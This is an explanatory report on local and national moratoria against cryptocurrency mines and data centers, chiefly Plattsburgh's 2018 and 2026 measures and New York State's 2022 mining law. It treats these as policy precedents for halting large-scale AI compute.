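# Moratoria on cryptocurrency mining and data centers as precedents for halting compute

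## How a government can stop a large computing facility

A moratorium on computing facilities is a temporary official stop on granting a permission they need, usually while the authority writes new rules. In March 2018, Plattsburgh, a small city in upstate New York, became the first US city to adopt one, against cryptocurrency mining. Singapore and Amsterdam paused new data centers in 2019. From 2021, Dublin had a de facto moratorium, a rule under which almost no application succeeded. In July 2026, New York became the first US state to pause very large data centers. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counts at least 222 local moratoria across 30 US states as of April 2026. The count includes stops on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, but most are on data centers. Local governments adopted more than half of the total within the previous year.

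Officials nearly always cited electricity, land, water, noise or emissions as reasons for these stops, and they were not responding to the dangers of AI. People who consider halting AI development still study these cases because training a large AI model takes a great deal of compute (chips and the time to run them), and the largest concentrations of compute are in buildings that need land, permits and power. A government that wanted to stop such training could withhold those.

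### Mines and data centers

A data center is a room, building or campus full of servers, storage and network equipment, and the machinery that powers and cools them. A cryptocurrency mine looks similar from outside, but its machines do only proof of work, the method Bitcoin and some other currencies use to confirm transactions. Machines compete by doing vast numbers of calculations, and the winner receives new coins.

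Engineers describe the size of either kind of site by the rate at which it uses electricity, in megawatts (MW). A 50 MW facility running at full power for a year uses 438 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 40,000 American homes use. Grid companies often state the size of a connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead, but for data centers the two numbers are close. Some of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, which are measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, so the ideal is 1.0. Amsterdam requires a PUE of 1.2 from new data centers, according to the trade publication DCD, so a site drawing 60 MW must deliver 50 MW to its computing equipment.

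Many data centers for everyday services such as banking and social media draw less than 30 MW, while Meta has planned a 2,000 MW site in Louisiana for AI training. Both figures come from a July 2025 white paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. Eubanks (2025), an engineer on the staff of Missouri's utility regulator, attached the paper to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.* Very large sites are called hyperscale data centers, but the legal threshold varies from place to place. New York's 2026 order sets it at 50 MW, and the Dutch national limit uses two measures, 70 MW of load and 10 hectares of land.

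Operators of cryptocurrency mines and data centers want cheap, uninterrupted power because their machines earn money around the clock. They can choose from many locations because their output travels over a cable. Miners have a strong reason to move wherever power is cheaper, since electricity is their main running cost and the reward for a given calculation is the same everywhere. They can switch their machines off at once, truck them to another state and have them running again within weeks. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), a study by the US Energy Information Administration, lists this mobility among the reasons officials struggle to track the industry's electricity demand. The agency could narrow its estimate only to between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity use.

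A data center is harder to move than a cryptocurrency mine. It has customers with contracts, and many of them expect almost unbroken service. The top tier of the industry's reliability scale allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. A data center also needs fiber links to those customers and to other networks, and a large internet exchange point drew much of the European industry to Amsterdam. The building may stand for decades, though its chips are replaced much sooner.

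AI training sites fall somewhere between cryptocurrency mines and other data centers. Users do not care where a model was trained, so the developer can choose a remote site. According to NERC's white paper, such sites commonly lack battery backup for the computing equipment. The software saves its progress at intervals, so a training run can resume from the last save after a power cut. A training site can therefore tolerate interruptions that a bank's data center could not, but its buildings and grid connection are no easier to move.

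### The permissions a facility needs

A developer first needs land. Most sites belong to private owners, and the government has a say at this stage only where it owns the land, as it does in most of Singapore. In the Netherlands, Meta's plan for a 200 MW data center at Zeewolde ended in 2022, DCD reported, after lawmakers declined to sell a part of the site that belonged to the government. A developer refused this early loses little beyond the planning work.

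The next means is zoning and building approval, which a town, city or county usually controls. Zoning rules allow some land uses as of right, meaning that officials must approve any plan that meets set conditions. Other uses need a discretionary permit, which officials may refuse on the merits of the particular project. Local officials can therefore gain considerable control without a moratorium by moving data centers from the first category to the second. Loudoun County in Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, did this after concluding that it had no lawful power to impose a blanket pause. American local governments have only as much authority as their state allows them, and Bommarito lists Pennsylvania and Virginia as states that forbid local moratoria altogether. West Virginia went further in 2025 and barred counties and cities from enforcing any local laws on data centers.

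State or national agencies generally issue environmental permits, which cover water use and the exhaust from backup diesel generators or an on-site power plant, among other things. New York's 2022 mining law withheld air permits from fossil-fuel plants that supplied mines with behind-the-meter power, which is electricity that a user generates on its own premises instead of drawing it from the public grid. Withholding a permit stops only projects that need it. New York's 2026 order pauses discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, but DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that towns may continue to issue their own approvals in the meantime.

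A network company or grid operator controls the grid connection, under rules that a regulator sets. Before it agrees to connect a facility, its engineers study whether the local lines and power stations can carry the new load. A refusal can leave an owner with planning consent, and even a finished building, but no electricity, unless the owner can generate it on site. Delay alone may have much the same effect. According to NERC's *Large Loads Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), some large users want to connect within one or two years, while a new transmission project can take a decade. Developers respond by filing speculative requests at several points on the grid to see which is quickest, so the size of a connection queue is a poor guide to how much they will build. New York's queue stood at nearly 12,000 MW in May 2026.

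Finally, a government can use the price of power, which a utility proposes and a regulator or city council approves. A high price can be enough to stop a cryptocurrency mine, though a company with rich customers may simply pay it. New York has a separate tariff class, high-density load, for customers who use a lot of electricity per square foot, and regulators created it with miners in mind.

Developers pursue several of these permissions at once, so in practice they don't follow the order strictly. Eubanks recommended that Missouri's utility regulator rule on a service agreement for a very large new customer only after the utility shows that the engineering studies are complete and that the customer controls its site, has any local zoning approval it needs, and has consulted the water, sewer and gas companies. A project needs approval from more than one of these bodies, and any of them can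 hold it up, so an authority that controls only one permission, even a small city's council, can impose a moratorium.

### The parts of a moratorium

A moratorium typically starts with a rush of applications that existing rules were not written to handle. In Plattsburgh, the trigger was electricity bills, which rose for residents when miners' demand pushed the city past its quota of power, according to WAMC's *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium*. In New York State in 2026, the trigger was the number and size of the projects. The governor spoke of 30 pending applications, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*.

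The legal instrument depends on who is acting. An American town may pass an interim zoning ordinance, which temporarily removes a use from the permitted list, or rely on its police power, its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Using the police power involves less demanding procedures, but Bommarito warns that a court may strike down the measure if it is in effect a zoning rule passed without the required hearings. A governor can issue an executive order, a legislature can pass a statute, and a regulator can direct the grid operator to act.

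A threshold or definition then determines which facilities the stop covers. Drafters often leave out the definition. Of the 348 moratorium texts Bommarito analyzed across all industries in the survey, 58.9% did not define the use they were stopping. Where a text sets a size threshold, the number matters a good deal. A 49 MW data center falls outside New York's executive order, but a bill that the state legislature passed in June 2026 would regulate data centers from 1 MW upward, with heavier duties at 5 and 20 MW. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was still on its way to the governor on December 2.

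The most common exemption is grandfathering, which spares facilities or applications that existed before the rule took effect. New York's order grandfathers only applications that the environmental agency had judged complete by the day the governor signed it, so a developer who had filed most of the paperwork was still subject to it. The order also exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own AI research consortium.

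The New York Department of State's guide for local governments, *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), advises that a moratorium last a reasonable time, in proportion to the work the town has to do, and have a fixed end date. The median moratorium in Bommarito's collection lasts 365 days. Cuddy & Feder's *Data Centers in New York* notes that some New York communities have barred data center permits for three years. The governor has said the state's pause will last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no deadline.

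New York's pause lasts until officials finish a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), a study of the effects of a whole class of projects rather than a single one. A moratorium differs from a plain ban in that officials have a task to complete, usually a study or a new zoning plan. Singapore's government used its pause to consult the industry and its customers on the terms for new capacity, according to EDB, the government's investment agency.

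A moratorium may end by expiring, by being repealed early, or by being replaced with permanent rules or a growth cap. The New York guide treats a growth cap as a different instrument because it allows a set amount of building in each period, while a moratorium allows none. Singapore moved toward a cap when it reopened, inviting companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity. A de facto moratorium can't end in these ways because there is no declared stop to lift.

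### New, expanded and running facilities

A stop on new facilities is the mildest form because nobody has to switch anything off. All the governments in the table below began with one. A stop on expansion goes further, since an operator who cannot open a second site may try to enlarge the first. Plattsburgh's moratorium and New York's 2026 order both cover expansion. But a limit on megawatts or floor area does not prevent an owner from replacing old chips with faster ones, so the amount of computing at a site can rise while its power use stays level.

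Shutting down running facilities differs from pausing new construction because it puts jobs, customers and existing investment at stake. Plattsburgh let its existing mines keep operating and set fines of up to $1,000 a day for violations of its new law, as American City & County's *Upstate New York city becomes first to place moratorium* reported. China is the major example of a shutdown. It banned the mining industry in May 2021, and many companies moved to the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later, according to the EIA. This movement of computing from a place that has stopped it to one that has not is called displacement. A pause on new construction can also cause displacement by leading investors to build elsewhere, but it does not cause companies to move machines already in use across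 a border.

### The main cases

New York State appears twice because its 2022 law on mining and its 2026 order on data centers are separate measures. Dublin has no formal dates, for the reason given above.

| Place | Dates | Lever | What it covered | Stated reasons | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plattsburgh, New York | March 2018 to early 2019 | Land-use approval | New or expanded commercial mines of any size | Residents' power bills; fire, health and safety | City lifted it after nearly a year of a possible 18 months |
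| Singapore | 2019 to 2022 | State land and approval of capacity | Growth in data centers generally | Land, water, energy, carbon emissions | Pilot call for applications |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 to 2020 | Building permits | All new data centers | Scarce space; fit with surroundings | New sites only in designated areas, with efficiency rules |
| Dublin | From 2021 | Grid connection | New data center connections, case by case | Security of electricity supply | No formal end; new national connection rules in December 2025 |
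| New York State (mining) | November 2022 to November 2024 | Air permits | Fossil-fuel plants powering proof-of-work mines behind the meter | Emissions and state climate targets | Two-year term ran out |
| New York State (data centers) | From July 2026 | Discretionary environmental permits | New or expanded data centers of 50 MW or more | Grid, water, air quality, noise, effects on host communities | In force until the state completes its GEIS |

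## Stopping land-use approvals and repricing power: Plattsburgh

Plattsburgh has about 20,000 residents and owns its electric utility, the Municipal Lighting Department. Under a contract from the 1950s, the department buys cheap hydropower from the state and passes the low price on to its customers. According to CoinDesk's *After Short-Lived Ban, City in Upstate NY Is Still Reckoning With Crypto* (2022), industrial customers paid 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and households 4.5 cents, when the national average was 13 cents.

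The contract covers a fixed amount, about 120 MW. The city uses less than half of that in summer, but residents heat their homes with electricity, and demand can exceed the limit in a cold winter. The city must then buy the rest on the open market at a higher price. The New York Municipal Power Agency (2018), which buys this supplemental power for 36 small public utilities, told state regulators in a filing that each utility recovered the cost by adding a purchased-power charge to all its customers' bills, in proportion to the electricity they used. A household whose electricity use had not changed therefore paid more whenever other customers pushed the city over its limit.

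Miners came to Plattsburgh in 2017 for the cheap power. By January 2018 two mining customers were drawing over 11 MW on a system of 122 MW, according to the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018). The larger, Coinmint, was based in Puerto Rico and had machines in a strip mall and a former wallpaper factory. The mayor, Colin Read, an economics professor, said that miners took between 10% and 25% of the city's power at any one time. The lower figure is about right for a winter month, but 11 MW is 25% of the load only when the whole city is using 44 MW.

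### What the miners added to bills

The commission, which regulates New York's utilities, attributed more than $200,000 of extra energy costs in January 2018 to the two miners. It said this raised the average home's total bill by over 6%, but did not publish the calculation. Residents reported far larger increases. One man at a public hearing described a $100 bill that had risen to $130, according to Electricity Forum's *Cryptocurrency firm in Plattsburgh fights $1 million electric charge*, and CoinDesk reported complaints at town hall meetings about bills hundreds of dollars higher than expected. A 6% rise would add only $6 to a $100 bill, and would add $100 only if the bill were already nearly $1,700.

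Most of the difference probably came from the weather. December and January were unusually cold, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining* noted at the time. Cold raises the bills of electrically heated homes because each household uses more power and because all the households together use up the cheap allotment sooner. The miners added to the bills, but by the commission's figures they did not cause most of the increase residents were complaining about.

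### The moratorium of March 2018

Read first presented the moratorium mainly as a safety measure. In WAMC's *Plattsburgh Mayor Proposes Local Law To Curb Cryptocurrency Mining Operations Within City*, he said that a single room of mining computers could draw about a megawatt and turn it all into heat, and that the city did not yet understand the fire risks or what its building code should require. At the March 15 hearing, he told the council that his goal was to protect ratepayers. The law covered both concerns. Its stated purpose, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bitcoin mining banned by New York town upset over soaring electricity bills* (2018), was to make time for new zoning or utility rules that would protect the city's "natural, historic, cultural and electrical resources".

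For 18 months, the city would not consider applications for new commercial cryptocurrency mines. Existing mines could keep operating but not expand, and violations carried daily fines. The city's lawyer confirmed at the hearing that the council could lift the moratorium early.

The law could only stop the load from growing while the city looked for another remedy. It could not lower anybody's bill, because the council let the 11 MW already connected keep running, and that load had helped push the city over its allotment. Doug Butdorf, who managed the industrial park in the former factory, told the council that other mining companies wanted to move in and that the park had been investing in space for them. He said the park was also looking for other sources of power so that the newcomers would not affect the city's customers.

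The chief financial officer of Mold-Rite Plastics, which employed nearly 500 people in the city, told the council that its electricity bill had gone up by $22,000 in a month and that higher rates would make it harder to compete abroad. A man who lived across the street from the industrial park complained about the noise of the fans and said the city had zoned the area for industry without considering the seven homes there. On the other side, a local businessman who gave seminars on cryptocurrency thought Plattsburgh could become a technology hub. Cristian Balan, who taught at the local state university, said that eighteen months was "a lifetime on the internet" and warned that technology companies of all kinds would take the moratorium as a sign that they were unwelcome.

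Coinmint's spokesman, Kyle Carlton, offered to discuss shutting the company's machines down for a few days whenever the city was nearing its allotment. He also said the company had paid as many as 100 contractors, though he was not sure how many of its roughly 40 employees worked in Plattsburgh. The council approved the moratorium unanimously and agreed to meet Carlton and other interested people to look for a solution.

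### Rider A

On March 15, the day of the moratorium, state regulators approved a different remedy, a new tariff called Rider A, in Case 18-E-0126. It took effect on March 23. The power agency had filed the request a month earlier on behalf of all its members. Read later recalled, incorrectly, that the city had petitioned the regulators on the day of the moratorium.

Plattsburgh was the largest system in the New York Municipal Power Agency, and a single miner could do much more harm to some of the smaller systems. In the village of Akron, meeting a request for 5 MW would have raised average power costs by about 54% and the typical household's total bill by about 30%. The agency also complained that miners brought almost no jobs or investment and that some had already moved away. If a utility built new lines for a miner that then left, it might never recover the money.

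Rider A applies to new and existing customers who use more than 250 kWh per square foot a year and have a maximum demand above 300 kW. The agency took the 250 kWh threshold from a 2016 study by a public utility in Chelan County, Washington, which had dealt with miners earlier. For equipment that runs around the clock, the threshold equals about 28.5 watts per square foot, so a 300 kW mine exceeds it if it occupies less than about 10,500 square feet. An ordinary factory would fall well below it. Among regular customers on the member systems, the highest use was about 150 kWh per square foot, at a packaging company. Customers who qualify for the state's economic development power are exempt, but that program generally requires 50 jobs per megawatt.

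The most important change is a separate purchased-power charge for these customers, which protects households from the cost of the miners' demand. The agency's filing describes the miners as always "on the margin", which means that the utility counts their electricity as the last it had to supply. Suppose the rest of the city uses 115 MW on a winter evening and the miners use 11 MW. The total is 6 MW above the 120 MW allotment, and the miners pay for all 6 MW because the city would have stayed below the limit without them. On a colder night, the rest of the city might use 125 MW, which would bring the overrun to 16 MW. Under Rider A, the miners would then pay for their 11 MW, and other customers, including households, would pay for the 5 MW by which their own use exceeded the allotment.

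The other terms deal with the risk that a miner will leave. The customer pays for a study of whether the system can carry the load, and then pays the full cost of any upgrade in advance. The utility refunds the upgrade payment over ten years. Each year it returns a tenth of the payment or that year's revenue from the customer, excluding the cost of power, whichever is less. A miner who paid $500,000 for new equipment and left after two years would get back at most $100,000. The customer must also provide a deposit or letter of credit worth two months' estimated bills.

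The commission approved all this as an emergency measure, without the usual period for public comment. It reasoned that miners were shifting costs to everybody else in the meantime and might not stay. Unlike the council, the commission was not trying to limit the number of miners. Rider A did not deny service to any miner willing to pay the full cost.

### Who paid for the overrun

The January figures show roughly what the new charge changed. An 11 MW load running for all 744 hours of the month uses about 8.2 million kWh, so the $200,000 comes to about 2.4 cents for each kWh the miners used. The table assumes that they used a tenth of the city's electricity that month, which is close to their share of the 122 MW system.

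| | Before Rider A | After Rider A |
|---|---|---|
| Two miners | $20,000 (0.24 cents per kWh) | $200,000 (2.4 cents per kWh) |
| All other customers | $180,000 (0.24 cents per kWh) | Nothing for the miners' overrun |

Adding 0.24 cents to a household rate of 4.5 cents raises it by a little over 5%, which is close to the commission's other figure, an estimate of just over 6%. The increase at Mold-Rite does not match as closely. CoinDesk gave the company's load as 5 MW, and at 0.24 cents per kWh the miners would have added about $9,000 to its monthly bill, less than half of the $22,000 it reported. The comparison is rough because the company may have been describing February instead of January, but something besides mining again seems to have contributed to the increase.

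The city bought its extra power on the spot market. Read said in one interview that it could pay a hundred times its usual wholesale rate there, and at the hearing he said 50 to 100 times. That could be true of the worst hours, but not of the average price for the month. If the usual rate was around 1 cent per kWh, a hundred times that is $1, and a month of the miners' electricity at that price would have cost more than $8 million. The actual extra cost was a small fraction of that. At $1 per kWh, $200,000 would supply both miners for about 18 hours.

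This bears on Carlton's offer to switch off. If a few hours of extreme prices produced most of the extra cost, a miner who stopped during those hours could have avoided most of it and lost only a day or so of mining. Once Rider A was in force, the city did not need to negotiate such shutdowns, because a miner who kept running at those times would pay the extra cost.

A charge of 2.4 cents was also unlikely to drive the miners away while Bitcoin was expensive. It would have raised Coinmint's power price from 1.9 cents to about 4.3 cents, still a third of the national average. Read estimated that the company had been making about $19 million a month in Plattsburgh at its height. Even if he overestimated tenfold, the extra $200,000 a month would have taken only about a tenth of the profit.

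### The early repeal

In October 2018 the council adopted a local law regulating mining operations but kept the moratorium in place. That month Ryan Brienza, chief executive of Zafra, a small local mining company, asked the councilors to end the moratorium, according to WAMC's *Plattsburgh Cryptocurrency Moratorium Questioned*. The city had allowed Zafra and one other existing operation to continue, but Zafra could not expand.

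In December Councilor Patrick McFarlin proposed repealing the moratorium because, he said, the October law had achieved its purpose. The council delayed a decision to revise the noise rules, then lifted the moratorium in February 2019, seven months early, by a vote of 5 to 1. McFarlin expected the October law to protect health and safety and Rider A to provide further protection against rising rates, but he warned that rates could still go up for other reasons. One resident at the meeting still thought all the city's customers were paying for the miners' extra power, and Read explained that Rider A had ended this almost a year earlier.

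No rush of new miners came to Plattsburgh, but the new rules were only part of the reason. Brienza said before the vote that much of the interest had disappeared because the price of Bitcoin and other currencies had fallen so far. The moratorium had clearly held Zafra back. Its effect on newcomers is harder to judge, since some of the companies that Butdorf mentioned in March 2018 might have lost interest by the autumn anyway.

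Better evidence comes from the following years, when mining boomed across the United States and Plattsburgh had no moratorium. In March 2022, CoinDesk found Coinmint running 10 MW in the city and Zafra building a 2 MW site, along with another miner of unknown size in the same industrial park. The total was probably not much above the 11 MW of early 2018. Rider A may well have helped keep it down, though a reporter's list of sites is weak evidence for that.

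The Municipal Lighting Department billed Coinmint $1,019,503 for the two-month deposit. Coinmint challenged the amount before the state commission in February 2019, arguing that the utility should have used an average of the company's monthly bills instead of the much higher winter ones. A hearing officer ruled against Coinmint in October, and the company appealed the next month. The ruling came from the utility regulator, not a court, although CoinDesk later described the dispute as a suit against the city. If Coinmint was still drawing about 11 MW, the deposit implies a winter price of about 6 cents per kWh, three times the basic industrial rate.

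Within a week of losing, Coinmint announced that it would move its Plattsburgh machines to Massena, in the same part of the state, for the winter of 2019–20. It blamed "exceptionally-high" electricity rates in Plattsburgh. The new charge would be highest in winter, so a seasonal move made sense. But Coinmint's landlord also evicted it from the industrial park that year, for reasons nobody would discuss, and Massena offered far more room. By 2022 the company reportedly had 80 MW there, in a former aluminum smelter.

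Both Read and his successor, Christopher Rosenquest, said that complaints about extreme bills stopped after Rider A. But the co-owner of a small board game shop told CoinDesk that the shop's monthly bill had risen from between $14 and $50 before the miners came to over $200. By then the miners had been paying for their own overruns for four years, so the increase probably had some other cause.

Rider A did not address jobs. Read said planners expected about 55 jobs per megawatt, while Coinmint had fewer than 10 employees in Plattsburgh altogether. Rosenquest was glad to sell the miners power the city would otherwise leave unused, but he worried they might take up supply that a better employer, such as a large marijuana grower, would want later.

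### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, the state authority that supplies Plattsburgh's hydropower raised its rates for municipal utilities. Ground News' *Mayor addresses NYPA electric rate increase impacting Plattsburgh residents* (2026) includes a statement from the new mayor, Wendell Hughes.

 In May, Hughes introduced the first of two local laws on large computing facilities.

The City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-1 of 2026* (2026) would turn the old complaint about jobs into a permit condition. It covers new mines, data centers and other uses of 1 MW or more, as well as existing ones that expand to that size. A facility of 1 MW to just under 2 MW would need at least 12 full-time employees on site, and one of 2 MW or more would need at least 18. The draft also sets a minimum of 6 for facilities between 0.5 and 1 MW, although these fall below its 1 MW threshold.

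The council said it wanted an economic benefit in proportion to the power consumed, but the staffing requirement stops rising at 2 MW. A 2 MW facility would need 9 employees per megawatt, while a 10 MW facility would need fewer than 2 per megawatt. Mold-Rite has about 90 per megawatt. The rule would therefore be hardest on small operators, though even Coinmint would have had to hire more people to meet it.

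An operator would also have to post a surety bond to guarantee its electricity bills. The utility would base the amount on expected charges, with a minimum of $1 million. For a 1 MW mine paying 4.3 cents per kWh, two months of electricity costs about $64,000, so the minimum is more than 15 times the deposit Rider A would require. The city could treat several sites under common control as one, which would prevent a company from splitting a mine to stay under the threshold. After notice and a hearing, it could also limit the electricity supply of an operator who broke the rules.

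The council scheduled a public hearing on P-1 for June 17. The law had probably not taken effect by August 20, when Hughes introduced the second proposal, because that proposal lists special permits and financial guarantees among the subjects the city still had to study.

The City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-2 of 2026* (2026) sets a new 12-month moratorium while the city rewrites its zoning. The 2018 law dealt only with cryptocurrency, but P-2 also names AI computing, machine learning, cloud services and data centers generally. The reasons are still local concerns about electricity demand, cooling, noise, fire protection and the effect on neighbors. The moratorium applies to commercial or industrial computing facilities that need high-density load service or have a connected demand of at least 300 kW. The state's own pause has a threshold of 50 MW, more than 160 times as high.

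City officials would issue no building permits, site plan approvals or certificates of occupancy for new or expanded facilities. They also would not approve converting a building or reopening a closed facility that needed city approval to restart. Existing facilities could keep running and replace equipment, as long as the replacement did not materially increase their electricity demand or processing capacity. The limit on processing capacity would in principle cover faster chips, but the city would enforce it by withholding land-use approvals, and an owner who swaps one computer for another in the same rack may not need any.

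The council could grant an exemption for extraordinary hardship unique to a property. It did not have to finish its studies within the 12 months, and it could extend the moratorium by passing another law.

Two passages in P-2 suggest a more recent conflict. The council cites "recent operational experience" with exceptionally large electricity users as a reason to review the zoning, and the law states that it does not affect the parties to pending litigation or contractual disputes. It does not name the users or a case. Coinmint's challenge to its deposit is the obvious earlier dispute, but it began seven years before, and nothing in the text connects the two. The clause on reopening closed facilities and the bond in P-1 would both make sense if a large customer had shut down or fallen behind on its bills. This is a guess based on the drafting, and the city may only have been guarding against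 that possibility.

The council had planned a hearing on P-2 for September 3 but was still considering the proposal six weeks later. On October 15, *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on "certain high energy use facilities"* (Bradley, 2026) reported that the council would hold a public hearing that night and then vote. If the council approved the proposal, the 12-month moratorium would begin when the city filed the law with New York's Secretary of State.

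## Withholding environmental permits: New York State

Plattsburgh could act against miners because it controlled local zoning and owned the electric utility. But a city's zoning does not apply in other towns, and a tariff like Rider A does not affect a mine that generates its own electricity. By 2020, a mine that generated its own electricity was operating at Greenidge, a power station in Torrey, a small town in the Finger Lakes region. The investment firm Atlas Holdings had bought the plant in 2014 and converted it from coal to natural gas. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Policy Brief on New York Cryptocurrency Mining*, Greenidge was the catalyst for the state's 2022 mining law.

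Greenidge had been a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand for electricity is high. In 2018 it supplied about 204,000 megawatt-hours to the public grid, according to company figures in Inside Climate News' *New York Bitcoin Miners Are Buying Up Power Plants*. In 2020 it supplied about 216,000 and generated another 132,000 for its own Bitcoin machines. Total output rose about 70% in two years, and mining accounted for more than 90% of the increase.

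In 2021 the company told potential investors that its mine would reach 41 MW by the end of June and 85 MW by the end of 2022, according to New York Focus' *A New Threat to New York's Clean Energy Goals* (2021). Running 85 MW of machines all year would use more than five times as much electricity as the mine used in 2020. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, estimated that the plant would emit the equivalent of 1.063 million tons of carbon dioxide a year near full capacity, 65% more than its permit allowed.

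Power plants in New York need an air permit from the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) and must renew it every five years. The state could therefore limit mines like Greenidge without owning the land or supplying the electricity.

### The test in the 2022 law

Chapter 628 of the Laws of 2022 barred the DEC from granting certain air permits for two years. The bill text, published by the New York State Senate (2021), sets out four conditions, and the bar applied only where all of them were met:

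1. The applicant ran a power plant that "utilizes a carbon-based fuel", such as gas or coal.
2. The plant supplied electricity behind the meter, "in whole or in part". A plant that sold most of its output to the grid still met this condition if it also powered a mine directly.
3. The user of that electricity was a cryptocurrency mine using proof of work.
4. The plant needed a new air permit, or a renewal that would let the mine use more electricity.

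The law defines proof of work by its effect on electricity use. Under the definition, competitors race to add the next block of transactions, and the algorithm adjusts the difficulty in a way that results in "increased energy usage for each competitor". This describes Bitcoin, whose network makes the calculations harder as more machines join. The definition excludes currencies that confirm transactions in other ways, including Ethereum, which abandoned proof of work in September 2022 while the bill awaited the governor's decision. It also excludes all other computing, so the DEC could still grant a permit to a gas plant that powered an AI data center, even if it had to deny one to the same plant powering a mine.

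Most mining remained legal. A company could open a mine of any size on grid power, even if that power came from gas plants. It could also build a mine beside its own hydroelectric dam or solar farm. A fossil-fuel plant that already powered a mine could renew its permit as long as the mine did not increase its electricity use.

The law also applied only to applications filed after it took effect. Greenidge had applied to renew its permit in March 2021, so the law did not cover the plant that had prompted it. The state and the company fought over that permit separately, eventually in court.

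### How much mining the law reached

New York did not require miners to report their electricity use, so any estimate is rough. For the study that the law required, the DEC found usable public information on 11 mining operations. *New York's Cryptocurrency Mining Moratorium Set a Template Others Are Watching*, an article on a cryptocurrency website, reports the study's estimate that these operations used 7.7 billion kWh a year, including 1.6 billion generated on site. These amounts equal constant loads of about 880 MW and 180 MW.

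If all the on-site power came from fossil fuels, the kind of plant the law covered supplied about a fifth of these mines' electricity. The website is a weak source for this, since it describes the law as a response to miners who had gathered around cheap hydropower, whom the law did not affect. But the on-site figure is plausible, because Greenidge's planned 85 MW would make up almost half of it.

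On-site plants probably had a larger share of the emissions. Earthjustice's estimate of Greenidge's emissions alone is about a third of the 3 million metric tons a year that the DEC attributed to all 11 operations. The comparison is rough because the Greenidge figure also covers power the plant sold to the grid.

The law allowed even this fifth of the mining to continue, but prevented new plants of the same kind and limited growth at existing ones. Miners on the grid could expand freely. The law did not affect Coinmint's 80 MW site in Massena, for example, which was more than seven times the size of the load that had led Plattsburgh to act.

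### The case for the law and against it

The legislature passed the mining law mainly because of climate policy. New York's 2019 Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act requires the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 and 85% below by 2050. In the mining law's findings, legislators predicted that the industry's growth would greatly increase energy use and affect compliance with those targets.

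An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Legislature, included a more specific complaint. Some fossil-fuel plants had fallen out of use as demand dropped and transmission lines improved, but miners were "bringing these plants back online". Because miners wanted power day and night, the plants ran far more than they had when they supplied the grid only occasionally. The state had reason to object, since it was counting on old plants falling out of use.

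Environmental groups including Earthjustice and the Sierra Club backed the bill, as did the health care workers' union 1199SEIU. The bill's Senate sponsor, Parker (2022), complained that the cryptocurrency industry had spent millions of dollars lobbying against it.

The Business Council of New York State's main objection, in *S.6486-D (Parker) / A.7389-C (Kelles)*, was that the law would not reduce total emissions and might increase them. Emissions could rise if miners moved from a New York gas plant to a state that burned more coal, but not if they moved to hydropower or stayed in New York and bought power from a cleaner grid. The objection is also weaker against a law meant to help New York meet its own emissions targets, because the state can meet those even if emissions rise elsewhere.

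The Assembly passed the bill on April 26, 2022. The Senate followed early on June 3, according to WRVO's *Landmark bill to limit cryptomining passes NY Legislature* (2022), and both sides regarded the measure as the first of its kind in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on November 22, almost six months later and two weeks after winning election. While the bill awaited her signature, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its brief, subtitled "From Moratorium to Task Force".

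The law covered only applications filed after it took effect, so the delay gave any plant owner who had followed the debate almost six months to file first.

### The study that missed its deadline

The law gave the DEC one year to complete a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) on proof-of-work mining. The statement had to cover the number and location of mines, their electricity and water use, emissions, expected growth, health effects, and economic costs and benefits. The department also had to accept public comments on a draft for 120 days and hold hearings in eight regions. To finish by November 22, 2023, it would have had to publish the draft by late July.

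It missed that date by almost two years. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) took comments on the draft scope, a plan of what the study would examine, until February 9, 2024. It released the final scope on April 10 (DEC, 2024). The moratorium ended that November, and the DEC didn't publish a draft of the study until May 2025.

The draft contains less new information than the legislature asked for. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains that the DEC could not confirm which of the 11 operations used proof of work, so it assumed that they all did and ran at full capacity. The emissions estimate of 3 million tons is therefore probably high for those 11, though it leaves out any mine without public information. The DEC expected emissions from grid-powered mines to fall because it assumed that renewable sources would supply 70% of the grid's electricity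 by 2030. But the state has acknowledged that it may miss its clean energy targets, and more mining would make them harder to reach.

The DEC listed policy options but adopted none of them as a rule. The state could ban mining outright or discourage it through business licenses. It could also require miners to disclose their energy sources, use zero-emission power, capture waste heat, or reduce their demand when the grid is under strain.

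Reinvent Albany (2025) reported that 28 environmental groups urged the DEC to finish the study quickly. The groups agreed with the study's account of pollution and energy demand but thought it neglected electricity bills, subsidies and the shortage of lasting jobs. They wrote that some miners paid as little as a tenth of what households paid for power. It is unclear whether the DEC has since completed the study.

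The two-year bar on permits lapsed in November 2024, so the DEC could again approve a new gas plant for a cryptocurrency mine, though it did not have to. A fossil-fuel plant still needs an air permit and a review under the climate law. The duty to complete the study also remains, since it has no end date.

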